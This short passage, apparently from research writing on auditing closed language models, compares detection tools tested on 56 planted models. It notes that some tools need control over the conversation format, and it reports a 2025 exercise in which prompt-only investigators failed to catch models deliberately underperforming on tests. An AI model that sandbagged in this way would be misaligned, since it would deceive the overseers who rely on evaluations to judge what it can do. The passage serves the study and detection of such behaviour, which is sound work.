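Outsiders studying a closed model have to work mainly from its text. The results from the 56 planted models are encouraging for them, because the three best tools didn't use activations. But two of those tools need control over the conversation format to make the model write the user's turn or continue plain text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Text may also be least informative when a model is hiding what it can do. In a 2025 exercise run by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify those deliberately doing badly on tests.
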